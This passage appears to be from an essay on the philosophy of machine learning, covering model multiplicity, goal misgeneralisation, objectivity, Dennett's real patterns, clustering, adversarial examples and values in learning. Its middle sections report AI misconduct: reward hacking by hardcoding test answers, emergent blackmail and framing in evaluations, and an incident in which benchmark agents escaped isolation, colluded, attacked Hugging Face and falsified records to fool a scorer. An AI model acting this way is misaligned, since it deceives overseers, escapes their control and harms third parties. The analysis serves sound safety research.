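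*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Black and colleagues that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". An applicant can reasonably ask why the bank used the model that refused her. Earlier work cited in the 2026 paper found that predictions vary most near the boundary between yes and no, and that the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

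Equally accurate models can disagree about a case because its outcome is uncertain or because the training data lacked similar cases. If an applicant has a 50 percent chance of repaying, no model can reliably predict whether they will repay, and some applicants will always fall close to the decision threshold. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that multiplicity is prevalent in noisy problems such as predicting reoffending. A long yellow mango, however, is definitely bad, and the shape and colour rules disagree about it only because the training sample contained none. For people from a group that is rare in the data, a disagreement between models may reflect missing examples more than an uncertain outcome.

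Another reply is that having many models is an opportunity, because if several are equally accurate, the bank can choose the one that is easiest to explain or discriminates least, without losing accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that for most noisy problems with tabular data, very simple models do about as well as complicated ones. The bank then has a reason for its choice that it can state publicly. Choosing a model this way helps most with unfairness between groups. It may help individuals less, since, according to research cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), imposing group fairness requirements can make individual decisions more arbitrary.

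Disagreement between models can also help correct them. Suppose one model predicts that 30 percent of a group of applicants will repay and another predicts 60 percent. At least one must be wrong by 15 points or more, and checking how many such applicants repaid can show which. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a method that finds groups on which models disagree substantially and uses outcomes to bring their predictions closer together. It needs enough outcomes from each group, so it works least well for the rarest kinds of applicant.

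Finally, the bank can measure how stable a decision is. The paper on recidivism describes self-consistency, the stability of a prediction across models that the same procedure produces from different samples of equal size. We can express this as the chance that two such models agree. That chance is about 90 percent if 95 percent of the models would approve an applicant, but only 52 percent if 60 percent would, which is close to the 50 percent chance that two coin tosses match. The bank could send unstable cases to a person or ask for more information.

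Always using the same model would make decisions repeatable, but it would not answer the applicant's complaint, because the seed behind that model was still arbitrary. The complaint is strong when a person's result depends on the seed and weak when nearly all good models agree on it. Even then the result may be wrong, because the models can all share a mistake, as the image classifiers did.

### Being selected by a reward and aiming at it

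The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where two goals can earn an agent the same reward throughout training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguished the training objective from any goal that the trained system pursues.

A small example shows how they can come apart. Suppose an agent chooses right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so p is 0.5. It goes right and receives a reward of r. In the simplest version of a common method called policy gradient, the algorithm then changes s by

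$$\Delta s=\eta\,r\,(1-p)$$

With a step size η of 0.2 and a reward of 1, s rises to 0.1 and p to about 0.52. A reward of 10 would raise s to 1 and p to 0.73. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent did. The agent does not have to receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this point. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza to get the reward. Turner later clarified that his argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of future rewards.

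### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents pursue when following a substitute for the reward no longer earns it. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every level.

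When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but gets little reward because it appears to pursue something else. Their formal definition requires that the behaviour be easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of an arbitrary program. Either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end" could explain the agent's behaviour, so they ran further tests, which favoured "go right".

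Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent instead learned to pursue the coin after further experience in the changed levels, without reward information there.

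A little variety in training is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese's position had varied within a nearby region during training. Their behaviour improved only gradually as that region grew.

Another maze experiment closely resembles the mango example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended, because the reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

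A less artificial failure occurred in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys, which was only a means to the reward, as something like a goal.

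Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, though humans care more about food and love. *Two notions of a goal* argues that the comparison is less helpful for explaining how learning creates goals, because humans acquire most of their goals from feedback during their lives. The essay distinguishes the success metric, which determines the behaviour that learning reinforces, from the target state, which the agent tries to bring about. In CoinRun, the success metric was based on reaching the coin, but the agent's target state was apparently being at the end of the level.

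### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Developers now often reward language models in training for passing automatic tests of computer code, and models find ways to pass the tests without doing the intended work. Developers call this reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to fix a bug in a program but instead installed a newer version of the program and read the fix there. The developers had another agent search the training environments for such loopholes, closed the ones it found and repeated this until it found no more. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during a single training run. Both papers are developers' accounts of their own work, and there may be loopholes that the searching agent was unable to find.

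If cheating on code affects a model's other behaviour, closing the loopholes matters beyond the tests themselves. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could get the reward by writing the expected answers directly into the program or by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions contained hints about both tricks.

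They then put the model in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a violation to gain influence. An automated auditor also looked for deception and cooperation with harmful requests. The combined misalignment score rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

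In five more runs, Jose and Stastny added instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable in this setting. These models cheated too, but their misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. So similar cheating under similar rewards had different effects on behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the instructions described the cheating.

The researchers also tried to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that said so. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat without the special instructions, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. This difference is larger than that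 from any of the other 125 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008 (1/126).

This is a form of underspecification in a fairly recent language model. The model's answers to questions about reward hacking did not reveal how later training would change its behaviour. Even the five ordinary runs differed noticeably in their misalignment scores, though all of them ended with a cheating rate of nearly 100 percent.

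The study covers one model and one training environment, and another language model did the scoring. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found less misalignment. It was rare in all their tests except the one about framing a colleague. Describing the cheating as acceptable had no measurable benefit, though they say the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. Cheating can evidently spread to other behaviour, but it is still unclear how often this happens in other models.

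### Agents that investigated their scorer

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides evidence about what trained agents pursue. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string. Many agents had accidentally received tasks with no solution. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

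METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concludes that the attack was "primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. The agents had found a way to produce the secret strings within hours, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. So they spent days trying to satisfy or deceive a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

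This is hard to explain as a habit of using tricks that had worked in training, because the agents reasoned about what would count as success and changed their plans accordingly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that although the agents made extensive efforts to falsify records of their actions, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; they were focused on the automatic scorer.

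Other details fit less well with the idea that each agent was trying to maximise its own score. Some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gain information for the group. The way they were recruited weakens this evidence, because the recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, which would be surprising if each were trying only to maximise its own score.

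Turner's test gives no result for this incident, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between completing it and getting a score. The score in an evaluation is also not a reward that changes the agent's weights, although training may have led agents to treat the two alike. METR relied largely on the agents' written reasoning, which it analysed with help from other AI systems, and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

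### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

At least three goals would explain a programming agent's good results in training: solving the user's problem, passing the tests, or obtaining reward.

| Situation | Aims to solve the problem | Aims to pass the tests | Aims for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are sound | Correct program | Correct program | Correct program |
| The tests are wrong | Correct program | Program that fits the tests | Program that fits the tests |
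| The tests no longer affect the reward | Correct program | Program that fits the tests | Whatever now earns reward |

Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests create the situation in the middle row. They can distinguish an agent that aims to solve the problem from one that aims to pass the tests. But an agent that writes the expected answers into its program may be aiming at either the tests or the reward, and the incorrect tests can't show which. Most examples of reward hacking have this limitation.

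In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many possible motivations would lead to behaviour that training rewards, so high reward doesn't show which of them an AI has. Redwood Research uses "motivation" to predict behaviour, without claiming that there is a matching mechanism inside the network. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that it still matters which motivation an AI has, because two systems that behaved identically in training can act very differently in use. It also acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

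Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, argues that models may learn to seek reward because it is a simple goal that applies to every task and needs no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that varied training environments may favour such general patterns, since what an agent learns about earning reward in one environment can help it in others. If so, the variety that corrected the CoinRun agents' behaviour could encourage a more capable system to attend to whatever determines the score. The behaviour on ExploitGym looks like an example.

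Some algorithms also come closer to seeking reward by design, such as a program that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Turner's claim is limited to model-free policy gradients, so the two claims conflict less than they first appear to.

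However, the CoinRun agent received the right reward throughout training and still ran past the coin. *Fitness-Seekers* itself argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking support similar goals equally well, and an agent that wanted to pass its tests or impress its grader could have earned the same rewards. There is also some doubt about how far language models act on stable goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) finds that the preferences of a range of recent models did not work as incentives for their behaviour, though it did not test the most advanced models.

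Calling reward a selection pressure is safe, since it describes how the algorithm works. Saying that a particular system pursues reward is a prediction about how it would behave in situations like the one in the bottom row of the table. Neither a high reward nor a record of cheating on broken tests confirms that prediction. The ExploitGym agents support a more limited claim, that some current agents reason about how a scorer works and go to great lengths to satisfy it. Testing whether they are reward optimisers in Turner's sense would require giving them solvable tasks and seeing whether they leave the work undone for the sake of the score.

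## What it would mean for a learned pattern to be objective

Suppose the shopper's line keeps predicting well, and she tells a friend that it marks an objective difference between good mangoes and bad ones. She might mean that no personal judgement went into drawing it, that it doesn't depend on anyone's values, that other people would find the same line on their own, or that the difference would exist even if nobody had looked for it. Some of these claims can be true of a line when others are false. Douglas (2004) distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and finds that, in all of them, whoever calls a result objective endorses it and asks others to trust it.

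### Four senses and how to test them

A procedure is free of personal judgement if anyone who follows it gets the same result. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, call this mechanical objectivity. Their later book, *Objectivity* (2007), traces the ideal to the mid-nineteenth century and to scientific atlases, the collections of reference images from which anatomists or botanists learn what to look for. According to *Picturing Objectivity* (2006), twentieth-century scientists came to doubt the ideal and wanted more room for interpretation. Training a model nearly meets this standard of mechanical objectivity, because the same code, data and random seed give very nearly the same model whoever runs the program. But somebody chose the code, the data and the seed, and running the program again doesn't test those choices.

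We can test whether a result is free from values by keeping the evidence fixed, changing what the people involved care about, and seeing whether the result changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from moral, social and political ones. Most philosophers think only the second group could threaten objectivity. Suppose the shopper estimates that a mango is good with probability 0.7, which is high enough for her to buy it. If she then loses her job and minds wasted money more, she may require a probability of 0.8. Her estimate can stay the same, but she no longer buys the mango. Philosophers dispute whether any learning procedure can keep values out altogether, and *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) criticises a parallel ideal of keeping out theory.

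Agreement is objective in a further sense if the inquirers reach it independently. Two copies of one image classifier, trained on the same pictures, share most of their mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even good agreement can leave it unclear what people have agreed on. Early thermometers containing mercury, air or water matched at 0 and 100 degrees, where their makers had fixed the scale, but gave different readings in between, and nobody could check those readings against the true temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators favoured air thermometers because these agreed best with one another. Air thermometers were therefore reliable, but not necessarily the most accurate, if there is a single real temperature to measure.

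In the most demanding sense, a pattern is objective if it corresponds to something that exists regardless of the inquirer, as a room has a temperature whether it feels hot or cold to the people in it. We can't test this directly, because nobody can compare a theory with an unobserved world. The closest substitute is to vary the observers, instruments and circumstances and see whether the pattern persists. Persistence still isn't proof, since a theory can predict well without being right about what produces the data.

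A consumer price index is mechanically objective but not free of values. Statisticians compute it by a fixed rule, so anyone with the same data gets the same number. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the index so that increases would no longer depend on political negotiation. But price data can't determine whose spending the index should reflect. If food prices rise by 10 percent and electronics prices fall by 5 percent, overall prices rise by 4 percent for a household that spends 60 percent of its money on food and the rest on electronics, but fall by 2 percent for one that spends 20 percent on food. Such indices also assume that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ethically charged.

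### A pattern in 900 cells

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposed a criterion for when a pattern is real. He wanted to defend the reality of beliefs, which we attribute to people partly to predict what they will do, but he began with a simpler example, a frame of 900 cells in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black cells with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. He printed six versions with different amounts of noise, made by flipping cells at random, and in the noisiest one nobody can see the bars.

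The bit map of a frame lists the colour of every cell and takes 900 bits. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. When the frame has little noise, the description "bars, except for cells 57, 88 and so on" is shorter, so the pattern exists. Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself.

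The saving depends on how we list the exceptions. Writing a number between 1 and 900 takes ten binary digits, so at 10 percent noise a plain list of 90 exceptions already needs 900 bits and saves nothing. A better code makes use of the noise rate. It spends log₂(1/q) bits on an event with probability q, so at 10 percent noise, a cell that fits the bars costs 0.15 bits and an exception costs 3.32. With n cells and noise rate p, the average total is

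$$n\left[p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\right]$$

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits with a plain list | Bits with the better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The last column gives log loss in bits. A model that predicts the bars with probability 0.9 has a total log loss of about 422 bits on the frame with 10 percent noise. Training on log loss is therefore a search for a shorter description of the labels.

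These totals leave out the description of the bars. Suppose it takes 50 bits. At 40 percent noise, the exceptions take 874 bits, so the whole description takes 924, more than the bit map. With 9,000 cells, however, the total is about 8,789 bits, 211 fewer than the bit map. Whether the same regularity meets the criterion can therefore depend on whether we consider only the frame or the larger world of data on which, as Dennett puts it, the frame is a window.

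We also have to fix the code before seeing the frame. Otherwise, someone could name a random frame "F" and claim to have described it in one letter. Dennett replies that a naming system must cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would need as many bits as the bit map. Structural risk minimisation has a similar rule against adding a class after seeing the sample. With a code fixed in advance, at most one frame in 2¹⁰⁰ can be shortened by 100 bits or more, so a saving of that size is almost never due to chance.

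A pattern can meet this criterion even if nobody notices it. If we split a frame's bits into groups of four and write each group as one symbol, we would struggle to tell the result from a random series, although it holds the same information. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that we miss.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes that Dennett considers a single signal, and that matters change if we want to reproduce a whole population of signals statistically. No short description gives the exact cells of his frame with 50 percent noise, but "toss a coin for each cell" is a short recipe for producing frames like it. So a model of a distribution can be simple even when each sample from it is random.

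### Two observers and one set of data

In Dennett's example, Jones sees the bars in a noisy frame and accepts the exceptions. Brown finds a complicated regularity among the exceptions and cuts his error rate to 5 percent. Both can make money betting on the next cell if they allow for their own error rates, and Jones may earn just as much because his pattern is easier to use and lets him place more bets. If the noise is 33 percent, and Jones needs 50 bits to describe his pattern while Brown needs 500, then describing the exceptions as well brings the totals to 873 bits for Jones and 758 for Brown. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, because both totals are below the 900 bits needed to list every cell.

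Brown's pattern contains Jones's, so the two patterns don't conflict much. In a more controversial case, Jones and Brown attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. They usually predict the same behaviour, but sometimes they disagree, possibly even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his account. Dennett concludes that both accounts may describe real patterns, with no deeper fact about which beliefs she really has. Ella's case differs from the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, because two scales for the same temperature never lead to different predictions.

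The criterion gives some reason to resist this conclusion. Suppose two patterns each get 20 percent of the 900 cells wrong and make their mistakes independently. With either pattern alone, recording the exceptions takes about 650 bits. Someone who uses both can be confident where they agree and treat the remaining cells as coin tosses, which takes about 486 bits. With enough data, this saving exceeds the bits needed to describe a second pattern, so the combination does better than either pattern alone. It still doesn't settle which pattern is right where they disagree, which was the question about Ella.

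Realists object that a description can be useful without matching any underlying structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, with less noise, in structures in the brain. The frames seem to support him, since the program that made them printed perfect bars and then added noise. But Dennett also made similar frames without starting from bars. He scattered dots around five centres, with no sharp edges, then repeatedly picked a strip three cells high and gave all three cells the majority colour. This produced bars with edges, though no step specified them. Dennett thinks someone can rationally describe both kinds of frame as bars, even if they know that the frames arose differently.

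Other philosophers doubt that the pattern is real. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a much better one and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett answers that a more exact description may be too laborious to use. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only for those who perceive it. If that were so, belief in it would be like belief in astrology, and nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns.

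The betting reply seems good against Rorty, but its criterion is easy to meet. The shopper could get rich by betting on the colour rule at her usual market, even though the rule failed at the other one. By this criterion, a shortcut such as the colour rule is a real pattern in the data that contain it. It is a pattern in mangoes in general only if it also holds in data from elsewhere.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates the idea on which the criterion rests, that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. Image classifiers give some reason for caution about this idea. A classifier that labels a photograph "frog" can shorten the list of labels, but it has not compressed the photograph, because nobody could reconstruct the pixels from that word.

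### Clusters and natural kinds

Clustering algorithms group cases by similarity, without labels. The groups may not be natural kinds, which are divisions in nature that support predictions and laws, as the chemical elements do. The common k-means algorithm searches for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each case to its nearest centre.

Suppose there are four mangoes, one for each combination of colour 0.2 or 0.8 and weight 300 or 400 grams, and a shopper asks a clustering algorithm for two groups. If she enters the weights in kilograms, they differ by only 0.1, less than the 0.6 difference in colour, and the algorithm groups the mangoes by colour. If she enters them in grams, they differ by 100, and it groups the mangoes by weight. If she rescales both measurements to have the same spread, the two groupings tie. The algorithm follows a fixed procedure, but its result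 depends on the shopper's choice of unit, which is not a property of the mangoes.

K-means also returns two groups when there are none. If the colours of many mangoes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it splits them at 0.5, which reduces the average squared distance to the centre by 75 percent. The compression criterion avoids this mistake. Naming a mango's group takes one bit, and its colour then takes one bit less to specify because the group narrows it to half the range, so the groups save nothing. If instead all the colours lie between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, naming the group still takes one bit but saves about 3.3 bits on the colour, for a net saving of about 2.3 bits per mango.

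No clustering algorithm removes the need for judgement. Jon Kleinberg proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that no method can meet three reasonable conditions at once. First, multiplying all distances by the same positive number should not change the groups. Second, each possible grouping should result from some set of distances. Third, the groups should stay the same if cases within each group move closer together and cases in different groups move further apart. A method that always returns two groups, for instance, breaks the second condition.

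A collection of pet photographs may divide into cats and dogs when we ask for two groups and into four breeds when we ask for four. Both answers can be right, so the dependence on our choice doesn't show that natural kinds are inventions. A good test of whether groups are natural kinds is whether they predict something the algorithm never saw. Cats have 38 chromosomes and dogs have 78, so a division into cats and dogs would pass, but a division into indoor and outdoor pictures would not. Compression alone is too weak a test, because photographs of pianos and laptops would also form neat groups, and neither is a natural kind. We also can't define natural kinds as whatever clustering finds, because some kinds may depend on properties that nobody has measured or that no feasible computation could pick out.

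### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a case, such as a picture, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, often so slightly that people notice no difference. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many such changes alter features that really do predict the label. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change δ that an adversary may make:

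$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature can predict a label accurately and still be invisible to people if its signal is spread thinly across an image. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose each value is on average 0.05 standard deviations above the mean in pictures of cats and 0.05 below it in pictures of dogs, with independent noise. Classifying a picture by a single value would be right only 52 percent of the time, but classifying it by the sum of all the values would be right 99.7 percent of the time. Lowering every value in a cat picture by 0.1 standard deviations would almost always cause it to be classified as a dog. Real pixel values are not independent, so this example is only an illustration.

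Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a trained network would assign it to another class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, who might still see a frog in a picture labelled "truck". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

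In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in a fixed order. Relying on visible features would then give the wrong answer on ordinary pictures, but the network still reached 43.7 percent accuracy on them. At that accuracy, its answers save at least 0.55 of the 3.32 bits needed to record which of ten equally common classes a picture belongs to. Describing the network takes far more bits than this saves on 10,000 test pictures. Strictly, then, the features are real patterns in Dennett's sense provided that there are many more pictures to record, or that the receiver can retrain the network from data the sender and receiver already share.

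Later work has narrowed the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some of the accuracy in the random version could come from visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened, though the harder version largely avoided this problem. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures, which shows that some adversarial examples exploit only the quirks of one model.

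*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden features were useful beyond supervised classification. They were much less useful to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures, whereas features that people can see transferred well. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden features are more like shortcuts specific to one style of training. Such features predict labels on new pictures from the same source but do badly on the test of agreement between independent inquirers.

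Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that adversarial examples may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the data and the way a network processes them. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. The flare is not an object in the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, a feature can carry information about the world without being a thing in it, and scientists would have to learn how the network produces the feature before they could rely on it.

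Human vision also seems to pick up some of these faint features, which at first appeared hidden from people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed one. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, though the effect was small.

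## Whether a learning procedure can be free of values and theory

When the shopper lost her job, she wanted to be surer that a mango was good before buying it, but her estimate of how likely it was to be good could stay the same. This suggests that machine learning could be kept free of values if predictions depended only on evidence and people used their values only to decide how to act on the predictions. Whether engineers can separate predictions from values in this way is disputed, partly because they can't get a prediction from data alone.

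### From underdetermination to values

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), asks whether even a superhuman engineer, with no interest in profit or fame, could build an algorithm free of values. She sets aside biased data and the choice of which problems to work on, since everyone agrees that values affect those. Her argument concerns the inference alone:

1. Data never settle a conclusion about unobserved cases.
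2. Every learner therefore needs something besides data to narrow down the options. Johnson calls such aids canons of inference. A preference for simple models is one.
3. Anyone who wants to keep social and political values out must use only epistemic canons, which serve the search for truth. The usual list comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
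4. Nobody can keep epistemic canons apart from social and political values.
5. So the inference itself depends on such values.

The counting argument supports the first two steps, so the dispute is mainly about step 4. Johnson defends that step with two arguments she develops from the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

Values can enter through how people justify their criteria for choosing theories. Kuhn's list of criteria favours theories that agree with accepted ones, while Longino's favours novel theories. If the accepted theories have long ignored women, people who object to that have a reason to prefer novelty, and people who are content with it have a reason to prefer consistency. Either choice then rests partly on politics. Similarly, an engineer may choose a model with few parameters because it is simple, or a more flexible one because the world is varied. To explain why simplicity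 matters more in a particular case, she will probably have to mention what the program is for.

The other argument is that values enter even if everyone accepts Kuhn's list, because how people apply a canon such as simplicity depends on their society. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson thinks the researchers who ran the trials treated one kind of body as standard for simplicity, and that it was the male body because men held a privileged position.

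The example supports step 4 less than it seems to. The assumption that men and women break down the drug alike was false, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy also had a reason to reject it. Social values may explain why nobody checked, but that wouldn't show that epistemic standards couldn't have exposed the mistake.

### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025), Sterkenburg agrees with part of Johnson's conclusion but thinks her argument moves too quickly. In a causal sense, it is trivially true that algorithms are value-laden, since every research project depends on somebody finding it worth doing. He therefore asks whether values supply the reasons for engineers' choices. A reason can motivate a choice or justify it. For example, a politician who owns a nursing home may vote for better care for the elderly because he expects to profit, and still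 be able to justify his vote by pointing to gaps in healthcare.

He then distinguishes the general learning rule, such as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, from the inductive bias, which comes from the model class or the prior.

Engineers can choose a bias for epistemic reasons. Suppose a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a particular crystal form. If she believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, she can conclude that other samples of the salt probably have the same form. She uses this assumption because she thinks it is true of crystals. It is a belief about a particular domain rather than a general preference, such as one for simplicity, so it isn't clear that Longino's arguments apply to it.

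The learning rules have epistemic justifications. ERM has a guarantee of accuracy for model classes of limited capacity. One argument for Bayesian learning is that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Johnson's argument relies on the social setting in which engineers develop a program, but theorists worked out these rules without any particular application in mind, so engineers in any setting can appeal to their results. Even the advice to keep the model class simple then rests on a condition for the accuracy guarantee, and engineers need not treat simplicity as a value in its own right.

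No inductive assumption, including a learner's bias, has a justification that would satisfy Hume. Sterkenburg points out that moral and political values can't provide one either, because they would then solve the problem of induction. The gap between data and conclusion shows that a learner must add something, but it doesn't show that this must be a value. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying their assumptions somewhere, and that where they stop is a pragmatic choice. Sterkenburg replies that this presupposes an account of justification on which engineers must make such a choice.

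He makes a similar objection to a 2021 argument by the philosopher Ravit Dotan. Drawing on the no-free-lunch theorems, she argued that accuracy can't decide between hypotheses without further assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates to help decide. He objects that an engineer can choose her assumptions because she expects them to produce accurate models in her domain.

This reply seems right about underdetermination. The chemist's belief about crystals is true or false whatever she cares about, so underdetermination doesn't rule out objectivity even in the most demanding sense, which is correspondence to something that exists regardless of the inquirer. It doesn't threaten mechanical objectivity either.

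### Reading handwritten digits

To see how much of this holds in practice, Sterkenburg looks at one of the first convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network took a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and output a digit from 0 to 9. The examples came from postcodes on letters that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office.

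LeCun and colleagues wanted few free parameters because this would lower the network's VC dimension and make it more likely to generalise. They used what they knew about shapes to decide which parameters they could do without. Small local features, such as the end of a stroke, help to identify a digit, and a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. A digit also stays the same digit if it moves a little to one side. So they had the network apply the same weights across the whole image. A detector for patches of 5 by 5 pixels fits into 144 positions in a 16 by 16 image, and sharing weights across those positions reduces the number of weights from 3,600 to 25.

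These decisions had epistemic reasons, both general (limited capacity) and local (facts about shapes). Others did not follow from any such reason. LeCun and colleagues minimised squared error because the zero-one loss gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They also had to choose a formula for each unit's output and a range from which to draw the starting weights. They had technical grounds for these choices, but other options might have been just as good for finding the truth. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a term from the philosopher Wendy Parker. He concludes that engineers cannot avoid non-epistemic judgements when they turn a learning rule into a working program.

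This conclusion is weaker than Johnson's, because most of these judgements concern convenience and computing time. Choosing a range for the starting weights is very different from deciding whose body counts as standard. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations are values of the same kind. They can still have social effects, since copies of BERT with nearly equal scores differed greatly in how much they relied on gender.

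Social judgements play a clearer role outside the learning algorithm. Somebody had to decide that letters from Buffalo were representative enough, and the network failed on some writing styles that were missing from the training set. The postal service would also have to decide whether to replace the people who sorted letters. Sterkenburg admits that choices at different stages affect each other in real projects, so his separation of the learning algorithm from the rest is partly a simplification.

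### When a mistake is too costly

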